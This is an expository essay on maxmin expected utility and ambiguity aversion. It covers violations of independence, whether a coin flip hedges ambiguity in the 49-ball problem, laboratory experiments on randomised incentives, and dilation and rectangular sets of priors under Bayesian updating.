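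Maxmin preferences violate the full independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any option, not only constant ones. The maxmin chooser is indifferent between a bet on $E$ and a sure 0.3. Mixing the bet on $E$ half and half with the bet against $E$ gives 0.5 whatever happens. Mixing the sure 0.3 half and half with the bet against $E$ gives a worst-case expected utility of only 0.3, so the chooser is not indifferent between the two mixtures.

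The same thing happens whenever the set contains two different priors, because some option $f$ then has different expected utilities under them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest expected utilities of $f$ over the set. Let $g$ be the option that yields $c - f$ in every state, for some constant $c$. The lowest expected utility of $g$ is $c - b$, and an even mixture of $f$ and $g$ yields $c/2$ in every state. Under independence, the mixture would be worth the average of the two lowest expected utilities, $(a + c - b)/2$, but it is worth $(b-a)/2$ more. In the example, this difference is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. The maxmin ranking therefore satisfies independence only if $a = b$ for every option, which means that the set has a single member.

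### Sweetening the bets

We can also see the conflict by comparing a fair coin flip between the two bets with slightly improved versions of the bets. The flip has a floor of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs of either the bet on $E$ or the bet against $E$ raises that bet's floor from 0.3 to 0.4. A maxmin chooser therefore strictly prefers the flip to each improved bet. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, whatever their prior.

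1. Suppose the flip is at least as good as each sweetened bet.
2. Then it is at least as good as a coin flip between the sweetened bets, whose expected utility is the average of theirs.
3. A flip between the sweetened bets is the original flip with 0.1 added in every case.
4. So the original flip would have to be at least as good as itself plus 0.1, which is false.

The argument works for any sweetening below 0.2, where the floor of each bet reaches 0.5. Private randomisation does not help here either, because if the menu contains the flip and one sweetened bet, choosing the bet with probability $\lambda$ lowers the floor to $0.5 - 0.1\lambda$.

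If a single menu contained both sweetened bets and all their mixtures, the chooser would toss a coin to pick one of the sweetened bets. This mixture has a floor of 0.6 and maximises expected utility when $P(E)$ is 0.5. The problem arises only when the options come in pairs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the chooser chooses between the flip and the sweetened bet on $E$, or between the flip and the sweetened bet against $E$. Someone who follows the maxmin ranking after seeing the pair always takes the flip, for an average of 0.5. Always taking the sweetened bet would average 0.6 whether or not $E$ happens.

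Critics of maxmin conclude that the rule does not reduce to expected utility, either as a ranking of options or as a guide to choosing step by step. Defenders of imprecise beliefs can grant that the ranking violates independence but deny that this is a fault. They can argue that choices should be judged by whether they leave the chooser worse off by the chooser's own standards, and that each choice from a convex menu is optimal under a prior the chooser takes seriously. They can add that the instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't specify which prior to use. But in the game with the pairs, the chooser does seem to end up worse off by their own standards, since they give up 0.1 under every prior in the set. A defender of maxmin needs to explain why the chooser would not play the game that way.

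One alternative is to keep the set of priors but replace the maxmin rule. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues for combining indeterminate beliefs with a rule called maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another if and only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The sweetened bet on $E$ is worth between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the prior, and the flip is worth 0.5, so maximality gives no preference between them. Maximality permits a person to take the flip from both pairs but does not recommend it.

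Maximality ranks one option above another only when that option has higher expected utility under every prior in the set, so the sweetening argument does not apply to it. But maximality often leaves the choice open. The essay suggests that a person can then choose on grounds other than aggregate utility, such as non-consequentialist constraints. When maximality ranks two options, the maxmin rule gives the same ranking. The maxmin rule departs from expected utility in the remaining comparisons, which it settles by comparing each option's lowest expected utility across the set.

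### Planning before the menu arrives

A defender of maxmin can also reply that the chooser should not treat the menus separately. Kuzmics's "Waldian" chooses a plan in advance, as Wald's statistician chooses a procedure before seeing the data. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two original menus the chooser gets, the one with a bet on $E$ or the one with a bet against $E$, and the chooser must choose a plan before the coin lands. The table gives each plan's average payoff over the two sides of the coin.

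| Plan | If $E$ happens | If $E$ does not happen | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take 0.4 from either menu | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bet on $E$, but take 0.4 from the other menu | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| bet against $E$, but take 0.4 from the other menu | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| bet from either menu | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maxmin plan is always to bet. This is an expected-utility choice, since it is the best plan for any $P(E)$ from 0.4 to 0.6. No single prior could explain always taking the 0.4, but a maxmin chooser who plans ahead will not do this, because always betting yields more in both states. In the game with the sweetened bets, such a chooser would plan to take the sweetened bet every time, for a minimum of 0.6.

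The reply does not fully remove the difference, because the prior that fits the plan depends on the coin. Suppose a biased coin selects the menu with the bet on $E$ nine times out of ten. The maxmin plan is now to bet against $E$ whenever possible, and to bet on $E$ only one time in nine when that bet is available. This plan yields 0.42 whether or not $E$ happens. Because it sometimes bets on $E$ and sometimes takes the sure 0.4, it maximises expected utility only if the two are equally good, which requires $P(E) = 0.4$. If the coin's bias is reversed, the corresponding plan requires $P(E) = 0.6$.

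A person with a single prior of 0.5 would always bet, whichever coin decided the menu. No single prior fits both of the maxmin chooser's plans, just as none fits the two original choices. The plans can be combined into a larger one that covers both coins, and the reduction then gives a single prior for that plan, but the same problem can arise between it and another plan. The Waldian reply works completely only for someone who makes a single plan covering every choice they will ever face and keeps to it. A maxmin chooser who can reconsider once the menu has arrived will go back to taking the 0.4.

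### Experiments that pay for one answer

Experimental economists often ask a subject several questions and choose one at random to determine the payment. They assume that subjects answer each question as if it were the only one. Bade (2015) shows in *Randomization Devices and the Elicitation of Ambiguity-Averse Preferences* that this procedure can instead let subjects hedge against ambiguity by planning their answers together.

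In Bade's example, an urn holds 30 blue balls and 60 that are green or red in unknown proportion. A bet on blue pays 5, and a bet on green or red pays 9. The agent thinks the probability of green is either 1/9 or 5/9. The bet on blue has an expected utility of 5/3, while the bets on green and red each have a minimum expected utility of 1. A maxmin agent therefore chooses blue over green and blue over red.

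Now the experimenter asks both questions and tosses a fair coin to decide which answer counts. Choosing blue both times is still worth 5/3, but choosing green in one question and red in the other is worth 3 under either prior. The agent therefore switches from blue to green and red. An experimenter who interpreted each answer as if its question had been asked alone would see no ambiguity aversion.

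Bade proves that this problem is general. Suppose an agent's preferences fit either the maxmin model or the smooth ambiguity model, and the agent treats a randomising device as independent of the ambiguous events. If the agent's answers never change, whichever questions the experimenter uses the device to combine, then the agent's preferences over the ambiguous options must be expected-utility preferences.

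Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, work out how this distorts a common way of measuring beliefs. A subject states a probability for $E$ and another for its complement. The experimenter picks one of the two events at random and draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the probability stated for that event, the subject gets a bet on the event. Otherwise the subject gets a lottery that wins with probability equal to the number.

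For a maxmin subject with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the true answers are 0.3 and 0.3. But if the subject treats the experiment as a single decision and thinks of the random draws as coming after the ambiguous event, answering 0.5 and 0.5 is better. The chance of winning is then 0.625, compared with 0.605 for the true answers, and neither depends on $P(E)$. If the whole interval lies below 0.5, the subject reports its upper end as the probability of $E$, and if it lies above 0.5, its lower end. A subject who reasons this way always gives two answers that add up to 1, so to the experimenter they look like those of someone with a single prior.

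The switch in Bade's example disappears if the set of priors allows the urn's odds to vary with the coin. The same change works for the bets on $E$. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two menus, and the set of priors includes one in which $P(E)$ is 0.3 if the coin selects the bet on $E$ and 0.7 if it selects the bet against $E$. Always betting then has a minimum expected payoff of 0.3, so the maxmin plan is to take the sure 0.4 from both menus, which now matches the separate choices.

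Even then, a single prior fits the plan, namely the one just described, under which the coin and $E$ are correlated. The reduction therefore still holds for the larger set, but few people would believe that a fair coin had anything to do with the event. Nehring (2016) makes the general point that representation theorems redescribe a class of behaviour in a compact mathematical form and do not explain it. The fact that some prior fits a person's choices is not evidence that the person believes it.

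### Trading at a known price

The same conflict arises when traders see the price before they decide. Suppose the asset in Greinecker and Kuzmics's example is worth 1 if $E$ happens and −1 if it does not, so its expected value is between −0.4 and 0.4. A risk-neutral maxmin trader then does not trade at a known price of either −0.2 or 0.2.

A risk-neutral expected-utility trader stays out at a price of −0.2 only if $P(E)$ is 0.4, and at a price of 0.2 only if $P(E)$ is 0.6. As with the two menus, no single prior is consistent with both decisions.

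James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used behaviour of this kind in 1992 to explain why many households own no shares. Greinecker and Kuzmics, following Kenneth Arrow, point out that risk aversion alone does not explain this. A risk-averse investor behaves like a risk-neutral one for small trades, so they buy or sell at least a little unless the price equals the expected value.

Other models of ambiguity aversion produce small trades instead of none. In an example from Greinecker and Kuzmics, a trader with smooth ambiguity preferences gives equal weight to priors of 1/4 and 3/4 for the high value. At a price of $p$ between −0.5 and 0.5 the trader wants to buy

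$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{0.5 - p}{0.5 + p}$$

units, up to the limit of one unit either way, where $\alpha$ measures ambiguity aversion and a negative amount means selling. With $\alpha = 10$ and a price of −0.2, this is about 0.08 units. A risk-neutral trader with a single prior of 0.5 would buy a whole unit.

A limit order combines the decisions at different prices into a single plan, so the random price serves as a hedge. In Greinecker and Kuzmics's simplest case, with continuously distributed prices that carry no information about the asset's value, the only undominated orders buy one unit below some cut-off price and sell one unit above it. This applies to both the smooth trader and the maxmin trader. Real traders can approximate these plans by combining standard orders that trade a fixed amount within a range of prices.

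One possible objection is that ambiguity-averse traders might consider the worst case separately at each price. Greinecker and Kuzmics examine this case in an appendix, where the trader allows for any relationship between the price and the asset's value. A maxmin trader may then place an order that does not trade at any price between −1 and 1. An expected-utility trader may place the same order if they believe that the asset's expected value at each price equals that price. This belief is much more natural than a correlation between a coin and an unrelated event, since it amounts to thinking that the market is informationally efficient.

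Greinecker and Kuzmics's conclusion that ambiguity aversion adds nothing to expected utility is right for any single limit order, but orders placed under different conditions can distinguish a maxmin trader from an expected-utility trader. When prices carry no information, an expected-utility trader sets the cut-off at the asset's expected value, regardless of how prices are distributed. A maxmin trader sets it at the median price if that lies between −0.4 and 0.4, because buying and selling are then equally likely and the asset's unknown value cancels out. If the median price is 0, the maxmin trader's order fits a $P(E)$ of 0.5. If the median rises to 0.2 with no news about the asset, the new order fits a $P(E)$ of 0.6, while an expected-utility trader would not move the cut-off.

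## Whether flipping a coin removes ambiguity

The reduction to expected utility applies to the 49-ball problem only if the chooser can mix the bets and Raiffa's coin has a floor of 0.5. The floor is 0.5 if we fix the colour of the ball and then calculate the probability that the coin flip picks the winning bet, but it is much lower if we fix the side of the coin first and then value the resulting bet.

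| | Ball is green | Ball is yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads: bet on green | win | lose |
| Tails: bet on yellow | lose | win |

Each column contains one win and one loss, so flipping the coin gives Raiffa's 0.5 whichever ball is drawn. In each row, the chooser holds an ordinary bet on one colour. If the urn could contain anything, both of these bets have a floor of 0, so a coin flip that always leads to one of them would seem to be worth 0 too. The coin flip is therefore better than white's 0.49 when valued by columns, but worse when valued by rows.

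For a fair coin that chooses between options $f$ and $h$, the column calculation is

$$\min_{p \in C}\left(\tfrac12 E_p[f] + \tfrac12 E_p[h]\right)$$

and the row calculation is

$$\tfrac12 \min_{p \in C} E_p[f] + \tfrac12 \min_{p \in C} E_p[h]$$

The column value is always at least as large as the row value, because it uses the same prior for both options, while the row value can combine the worst prior for $f$ with a different worst prior for $h$. If the probability of green lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the column value is 0.5 and the row value is 0.3. The two values are always equal for an expected-utility maximiser, who has a single prior.

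When the coin lands after the experimenter has drawn the ball (ex post randomisation), it is natural to think in terms of the columns, because only the coin's known odds remain. The rows suit a coin that lands first (ex ante randomisation) and leaves the chooser with an ambiguous bet. A chooser who values the two equally satisfies an axiom called reversal of order.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) contrast reversal of order with statewise monotonicity, which treats the sides of the coin as states. Under statewise monotonicity, anyone who prefers what one option gives to what another gives on each side of the coin must prefer the first option overall. Nobody who strictly prefers white to both green and yellow can satisfy both conditions. By statewise monotonicity, they must prefer white on both sides to green on heads and yellow on tails. But reversal of order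 makes the green and yellow combination equivalent to a known 0.5 chance of winning, which is better than the 0.49 chance with white.

### Models of early and late coins

The problem does not come up in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. They mix options state by state, which amounts to flipping the coin after the state is determined, and their uncertainty aversion axiom concerns only such mixtures. Kuzmics and colleagues remark that ambiguity aversion can be regarded as a preference for randomisation, and refer to Eichberger and Kelsey's 1996 article *Uncertainty Aversion and Preference for Randomisation*. But a preference for flipping a coin after the state is determined does not settle how to evaluate a coin flipped beforehand.

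In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Saito (2015) treats the answer as dependent on the agent's belief that randomising eliminates the effects of uncertainty, and proves that this belief can be identified from the agent's preferences over menus. Suppose the agent gives weight $\delta$ to the column value and $1-\delta$ to the row value. If every composition of the urn is possible, the coin is worth $0.5\delta$ and beats white only if $\delta$ is above 0.98. If the probability of green lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the coin is worth $0.3 + 0.2\delta$, and $\delta$ must be above 0.95. Even at $\delta = 1$ the coin is worth only 0.01 more than white, so a slight doubt that randomising works makes the agent prefer white.

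Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, suggest where such a doubt could come from. Their agent believes that part of the uncertainty is already settled before the agent moves and that the rest is settled afterwards. The part already settled is a scenario, which is itself a set of priors $C$ from some collection $\mathcal{C}$. The prior within $C$ is settled later. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, write the value of an early randomisation in this model as

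$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_f q(f) \min_{p \in C} E_p[f]$$

where $q(f)$ is the probability that the randomisation selects $f$. The outer minimum fixes one scenario for all the options. The inner minimum comes after the coin has landed, so it can be at a different prior for each option.

Suppose one supplier packs between 20 and 40 green balls and another packs between 60 and 80. The chooser thinks that the supplier is already fixed but treats the exact number of green balls as still open. Across both suppliers, green and yellow each have a minimum probability of 0.2. Under the first supplier, green is worth at least 0.2 and yellow at least 0.6, so the coin is worth their average, 0.4. The average is the same under the second supplier. The coin therefore removes part of the ambiguity but is still worse than white. It would be worth 0.5 if each supplier scenario contained a single prior,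 and only 0.2 if a single scenario contained every value from 0.2 to 0.8.

In Ke and Zhang's model, the reduction is guaranteed only when the scenarios are single priors. In the example with two suppliers, white remains the best choice even when the chooser can pick a bet by any coin toss, yet no probability of green makes white the best bet. The minimax theorem still gives a belief that supports white, but it is a strange one because the probability of green depends on the bet. Green has a probability of 0.4 if the chooser ends up betting on green and 0.6 if the chooser ends up betting on yellow.

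Akita and Nakamura's own model makes early coins unattractive. They imagine an agent who can bet on whether it will be at least 20°C in Athens, or on the same event in Beijing, and who knows little about either city. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet either way, and it makes the weather in both cities relevant instead of one. The value of an early randomisation is now

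$$\max_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \left[\, \sum_f q(f) \min_{p \in C} E_p[f] - k(C) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ contains the sets of priors the agent could adopt, and $k(C)$ is the cost of adopting $C$, which is higher for smaller sets. On one interpretation, this cost is the mental effort of ruling out unreasonable priors. A coin toss between two bets is a burden because the agent must evaluate both with the same set, and the set that suits one may not suit the other.

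In one example with two states and no costs, an agent can adopt any interval of length one half for the probability of an event. The agent adopts the interval from 0.5 to 1 for a bet on the event and the interval from 0 to 0.5 for a bet against it, so each bet is worth 0.5. An early coin toss between the two bets is worth only 0.25, whichever interval the agent adopts. When no option includes an early coin toss, the agent makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser who thinks the event has a probability of one half.

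If only one set is available, at no cost, the formula becomes the row calculation. In every version of the model, an early coin is worth at most as much as the best option it might select. So if someone chooses white from the three separate bets, adding early coins to the menu cannot change that choice, and the reduction fails. A late coin is still worth 0.5 in this model, as it is in Ke and Zhang's.

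An example by the economist Mark Machina partly motivates Akita and Nakamura's model. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. The first bet pays 100 on red or blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. The second pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. If every division of the colours is possible and the payoffs are utilities, the lowest expected payoff of each bet is 50, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. Machina expected people to prefer the first bet, which depends only on the split between green and purple, and a 2010 experiment by L'Haridon and Placido confirmed this. The result supports the idea that people dislike facing several ambiguous events at once. It is weaker support for the idea that they dislike a coin toss between green and yellow in the 49-ball problem, where both bets depend on the same urn.

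### Flipping again

Suppose a maxmin chooser accepts the column calculation, tosses a coin and gets heads. The chooser now prefers betting on white to betting on green, and prefers tossing again to both, since a fresh toss is worth 0.5 by the same calculation. But the next toss leaves the chooser in the same position. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that this could go on indefinitely, and that the chooser may end up betting on white after all. A chooser who foresees this has no reason to value their own coin toss at 0.5.

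An expected-utility maximiser with a prior of 0.5 could also have chosen the coin, but would have no reason to abandon that choice after heads, because the bet on green is still worth 0.5 to them and white is still worth 0.49. The reduction therefore matches the maxmin chooser to this person when they choose the coin, but not after it lands.

Akita and Nakamura connect the problem to the preference for early coins in Ke and Zhang's model. An agent may rank $f$ above $g$ and $g$ above $h$, but prefer a coin toss between $g$ and $h$ to $f$. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent would then rather have $f$. Agents who dislike early coins avoid the problem because they never randomise over inferior options when a better one is available. But if the coin is independent of the urn, such an agent accepts a plan that wins 49 per cent of the time when one that wins 50 per cent was available. *Randomization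 and Dynamic Consistency* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2016) also studies how randomisation affects consistency over time.

The other way to hold the chooser to the coin's result is to have the experimenter toss the coin and place the bet, ideally after the ball has been drawn, when the chooser can no longer reconsider. Kuzmics and colleagues give four possible reasons for betting on white despite Raiffa's argument: the chooser might lack such a commitment, not think of randomising, not follow the reasoning, or have no coin. Their experiment tries to separate these reasons.

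### An experiment with two videos

In 2018 and 2020 Kuzmics and colleagues ran the 49-ball problem with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students saw the white and red ping-pong balls in clear tubes before the balls went into one box, but learned nothing about the mix of colours in the other. Each student made only one choice, so none could hedge across questions in the way Bade described.

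Some students could choose only white, green or yellow. Others had a fourth option, in which a student acting as monitor would draw the balls, show them to everyone and only then toss a coin to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. The experimenters carried out the bet, so students who chose this option could not back out.

Before choosing, some students also watched short videos, which contained no new information about the prizes or the odds. One video goes through the table above by column, explaining that the coin wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The other goes through it by row, explaining that the chance of winning depends on an unknown number of green balls after heads and an unknown number of yellow balls after tails. Both end with a reminder that white wins with probability 49 per cent, and neither recommends a bet. Students without the coin option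 first watched an explanation of how to toss an imaginary coin. Students who saw both videos could replay them before choosing, and the order of the videos made no difference.

| Coin option | Videos | White | Green | Yellow | Coin | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | none | 45% | 41% | 14% | | 58 |
| No | columns | 27% | 55% | 18% | | 44 |
| No | both | 58% | 28% | 13% | | 60 |
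| Yes | none | 37% | 26% | 11% | 26% | 54 |
| Yes | columns | 29% | 2% | 2% | 67% | 48 |
| Yes | rows | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 44 |
| Yes | both | 23% | 13% | 9% | 55% | 56 |

The researchers planned two sets of tests. The first checked whether the videos changed choices at all, counting green and yellow together. With the coin option, choices changed significantly both for the column video alone (p < 0.001) and for the two videos together (p = 0.007). Without it, the evidence of a change was weaker (p = 0.067 and p = 0.142, respectively). The second set checked whether watching both videos made white less popular. With the coin option, white's share fell from 37 to 23 per cent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Without the coin option, white became more popular.

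A further test compared the students with and without the coin option. Without videos, the share choosing white did not differ significantly (p = 0.402). After both videos, 58 per cent chose white without the coin option and 23 per cent with it (p < 0.001). The researchers say they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data and report it to draw attention to the difference.

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the videos must have changed what the students understood, since they could not change what the students wanted. A choice made after the standard instructions may therefore be a mistake and not a preference. They also argue that reflection moved people towards models of ambiguity aversion, which allow choosing white only when the coin is not on the menu. If we take the choices after both videos as true preferences, at least 23 per cent of students fit none of these models,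 and at most 35 per cent fit models of ambiguity aversion but not expected utility. Expected utility can explain the choices of the rest.

The evidence for the second conclusion is thinner. The planned tests do not establish a rise in choices of white among students without the coin option, and each group had different students, so nobody observed a person changing their mind. In the groups without the coin option, 17 per cent of students said afterwards that the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3 per cent in the groups with it. Those students' choices are hard to treat as settled preferences. Expected utility also explains the choice of the coin only for students who thought green and yellow exactly equally likely.

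The pattern fits the commitment problem. Among students without the coin option, 27 per cent chose white after the column video alone and 58 per cent after both videos. With the coin option, the figures were 29 and 23 per cent. A student without the option who imagines tossing a coin does so before the monitor draws the ball and is not bound by the result, so the row video describes that student's situation fairly well. A student whose coin the monitor tosses last has much less reason to be swayed by that video. But the groups were small, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test this explanation.

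A companion experiment removed the coin but left another source of randomness. The experimenters were to draw two balls from the ambiguous urn before the bet, replacing each one, and the students had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible pair of colours. Kuzmics and colleagues found that 18 of 27 students chose a plan that no monotone model of ambiguity aversion allows. The most popular plan, chosen by 13 students, was to bet on the colour that came up twice and on white if the two colours differed.

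This is a poor plan because the order of mixed draws works as a coin toss. Green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains. Someone who bets on green in the first case and yellow in the second therefore wins half the time after mixed draws, against 49 per cent for white. Fifteen of the 17 students who bet on white after both kinds of mixed draw said that they would also have bet on white without any draws, which suggests that they treated the two problems alike. They may simply not have noticed the hedge, which is harder to spot here than in the original problem. With 27 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share choosing such plans runs from 46 to 83 per cent.

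### Timing in the laboratory

Experimenters can also study timing by paying subjects for one randomly chosen answer, since the random payment can serve as a hedge. In Baillon, Halevy and Li's experiment, one bag held one red chip and one blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. Subjects could win €10 by betting on the known bag or €10.20 by betting on the unknown one. Choosing the known bag despite its smaller prize therefore showed a strict dislike of ambiguity.

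Of the 84 subjects who answered only one question, for the colour of their choice, 50 per cent chose the known bag. Two other groups, of 87 subjects each, answered the question for both colours, and a die decided which answer would count. As in Bade's example, choosing the ambiguous bet both times removes the ambiguity. In one group the die roll came before the choices and the draw, and its result stayed in a sealed envelope, while in the other the die roll came last. The share who chose the known bag for both colours was lower, at 28.7 per cent with the early roll and 25.3 per cent with the late one.

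Both falls were significant, but the difference between early and late was not (p = 0.73). Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated each question separately, while the other half combined the questions into one problem and ignored the order of events. Subjects who went by rows would have stayed with the known bag when the roll came first, and the results suggest there were few such subjects.

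A follow-up with 215 subjects tested the idea, behind Saito's and Ke and Zhang's models, that a coin flip cannot hedge against uncertainty resolved after the flip. The experimenters sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the question had been randomly chosen. Under those models, random payment should then no longer have worked as a hedge. The share of subjects showing strict ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than without it, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.093), and none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The pandemic had forced the researchers to stop early. In the groups with a single question, filling the bag after the choice did not make subjects more averse to ambiguity, so there was no sign that they had been randomizing mentally.

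A larger replication did not reproduce the main result. The 2025 revision of *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity* (Aoyama and Hanaki, 2024) added laboratory experiments with more than 660 participants at four Japanese universities. In their repeat of the original design, 35.5 per cent of participants showed strict ambiguity aversion with a single question, 45.5 per cent with an early die roll and 40.5 per cent with a late one. None of the differences was significant, although the groups were large enough to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. In Aoyama and Hanaki's own design, the share was 44.2 per cent without random payment and 49.1 per cent with it.

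Aoyama and Hanaki suspect that the Japanese students were more inclined to consider each question separately. Earlier studies found that 28 to about 70 per cent of people do this. If Aoyama and Hanaki are right, their results provide little evidence about timing, because the timing of a hedge cannot matter to someone who never combines the questions.

In *Hedging and Ambiguity*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) had subjects place two bets on the same ambiguous draw, with a coin deciding which bet would count. They varied the order of the draw, the coin toss and the decision. Kuzmics and colleagues report that this experiment and two earlier ones found few people choosing the hedge and no effect of timing. If people rarely use the coin and do not care when it is tossed, neither the column calculation nor the row calculation describes them well.

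### When an agent should count on the coin

Most of these results concern how people behave. They matter to economists who want to explain low share ownership or measure attitudes to ambiguity, and they suggest that many people who bet on white are not doing a maxmin calculation. But white would not be a good choice, or the coin a good hedge, just because most people chose it.

Kuzmics and colleagues intend their experiment to bear on how people should choose. They count a choice as normatively appealing to a person who would still make it after thorough reflection, a definition they take from Ellsberg's doctoral thesis and from Gilboa. By that standard, the 58 per cent are some evidence for ambiguity aversion when no binding coin is available. But two videos lasting about five minutes prompt only modest reflection, and people can stand by a mistake. The choice of white over the coin, made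 by 23 per cent, is hard to defend on any of the models here. The coin was late and binding, so these students passed up a better chance of the same prize whichever ball came out.

When the coin is tossed before the draw, the argument depends on whether the urn's contents could be related to the toss. The row calculation applies the maxmin rule to a larger set of priors that lets the urn's odds vary with the coin, like the set that removed the hedge in Bade's example. Such a set is sensible if an opponent fills the urn after seeing the coin, because green can then have its lowest probability after one result and yellow its lowest after the other. If someone filled the urn before the toss and the coin is ordinary, the chooser has no reason to suspect a connection, and the plan wins half the time whether the coin is tossed before or after the draw.

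A maxmin agent can treat the coin as a hedge if the toss is independent of the unknown facts and the agent will follow the result. Mixtures of the bets are then available, and the reduction applies to the set of options that includes them. An agent that will reconsider after the toss can choose only among the separate bets, of which the bet on white has the highest minimum expected utility.

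## Planning ahead and learning from evidence

A coin toss helps a maxmin agent only if the agent will follow the result, and learning from evidence raises the same issue of commitment. Suppose an agent decides in advance what it will do after each possible observation. The available plans and their mixtures form a convex menu, so if the set of priors is also convex, the best plan maximises expected utility under some prior in the set. But if the agent waits for the evidence, updates every prior by Bayes' rule and then applies the maxmin rule to the updated priors, it may act in a way that does not maximise expected utility under any prior.

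### Evidence that widens the range of probabilities

Let $H$ be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let $U$ be an event, independent of the coin, whose probability $u$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent holds a bet that yields utility 1 if $H$ happens and 0 otherwise, and may exchange it for a sure utility of 0.4. The bet has expected utility 0.5 under every prior, so the agent keeps it.

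Now suppose that before deciding, the agent learns whether $H$ and $U$ match, meaning that both happen or neither does. The probabilities of the four cases are:

| | $U$ happens | $U$ does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | $u/2$ (match) | $(1-u)/2$ (differ) |
| Tails | $u/2$ (differ) | $(1-u)/2$ (match) |

A match has probability 1/2 whatever $u$ is. The probability of heads is $u$ given a match and $1-u$ given a difference, so in either case it now lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet's minimum expected value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so the agent takes the sure 0.4 whether it learns of a match or a difference.

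Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes it as an inference that becomes strictly less precise whatever the evidence, which is unsettling because one expects at least some evidence to make an opinion more precise.

The wider range is defensible in itself. Once the agent learns that the two events match, it knows that heads came up exactly if $U$ happened, so any doubt about $U$ carries over to the coin. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe an example from the statistician Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The second toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads before the first toss, but afterwards that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. They find this widening, called dilation, quite reasonable but say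 that it interacts badly with the worst-case rule. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, also defends sets of probabilities against "the so-called problem of dilation".

The trouble shows up when we compare the agent's possible plans before it learns anything.

| Plan | Expected utility | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keep the bet whatever happens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| keep it after a match, otherwise take 0.4 | $0.2 + u/2$ | 0.35 |
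| keep it after a difference, otherwise take 0.4 | $0.7 - u/2$ | 0.35 |
| take 0.4 whatever happens | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The maxmin plan is to keep the bet, and no mixture of the plans improves on it. It is also the best plan under any prior with $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6, as the reduction requires. An agent that updates every prior and chooses afresh follows the last plan instead, and gets 0.1 less under every prior. Taking the 0.4 after a match is best only if $u$ is at most 0.4, and taking it after a difference is best only if $u$ is at least 0.6, so no single prior justifies both choices. The same conflict arose when a maxmin chooser faced two menus separately.

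If the agent knows it will behave like this, it should be willing to pay up to 0.1 to avoid finding out whether the events match. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free evidence in a problem like this, because it can always ignore what it learns.

### Rectangular sets of priors

The agent's set of priors in this example is convex, since averaging two values of $u$ gives another value in the range. Convexity therefore does not prevent the inconsistency. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives the condition that does, called rectangularity.

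Suppose the agent will learn whether $F$ or its complement $F'$ is true. Each prior consists of a probability for $F$, a conditional distribution given $F$ and another given $F'$. A set of priors is rectangular if we can take these parts from different members and always get another member. For any $m$, $p$ and $p'$ in the set, it must also contain

$$m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(F')\,p'(\cdot \mid F')$$

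With more than two stages, the same must hold at every stage.

The set in the coin example fails this test. A combined prior can take its conditional distribution after a match from the prior with $u = 0.3$, and its conditional distribution after a difference from the prior with $u = 0.7$. Heads then has probability 0.3 in both cases, and therefore 0.3 overall. The combined prior is not in the original set, because every prior in that set gives heads a probability of 0.5.

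Adding all the missing combinations gives the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The lowest expected value of the bet on heads is now 0.3 from the start, so the agent prefers the sure 0.4 both before and after it learns the evidence. Its choices are consistent, and a single prior supports its plan. But it refuses a bet on a fair coin, even though the bet has an expected value of 0.5 under every prior in the original set.

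Taking the convex hull of a maxmin agent's set of priors never changes any option's minimum expected utility, but taking the rectangular hull can lower it. A set can be rectangular without being convex. For example, the probability of heads might be either 0.3 or 0.7 after a match and, separately, either 0.3 or 0.7 after a difference. The four combinations form a rectangular set that does not contain their averages. Grünwald and Halpern point out that consistency does not require convexity.

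*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) notes that the original set of priors and its rectangular hull become identical after updating on any of the expected evidence. Enlarging the set to its hull therefore does not change the agent's later choices, and it makes the earlier choices consistent with them.

Under Epstein and Schneider's dynamic consistency axiom, if two plans are the same up to now and one will be at least as good as the other at the next stage whatever happens, it must also be at least as good now. Suppose the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms after every history, and every possible history has positive probability under every prior. Epstein and Schneider prove that the preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A dynamically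 consistent agent can work backwards from the end, taking the worst case one step at a time.

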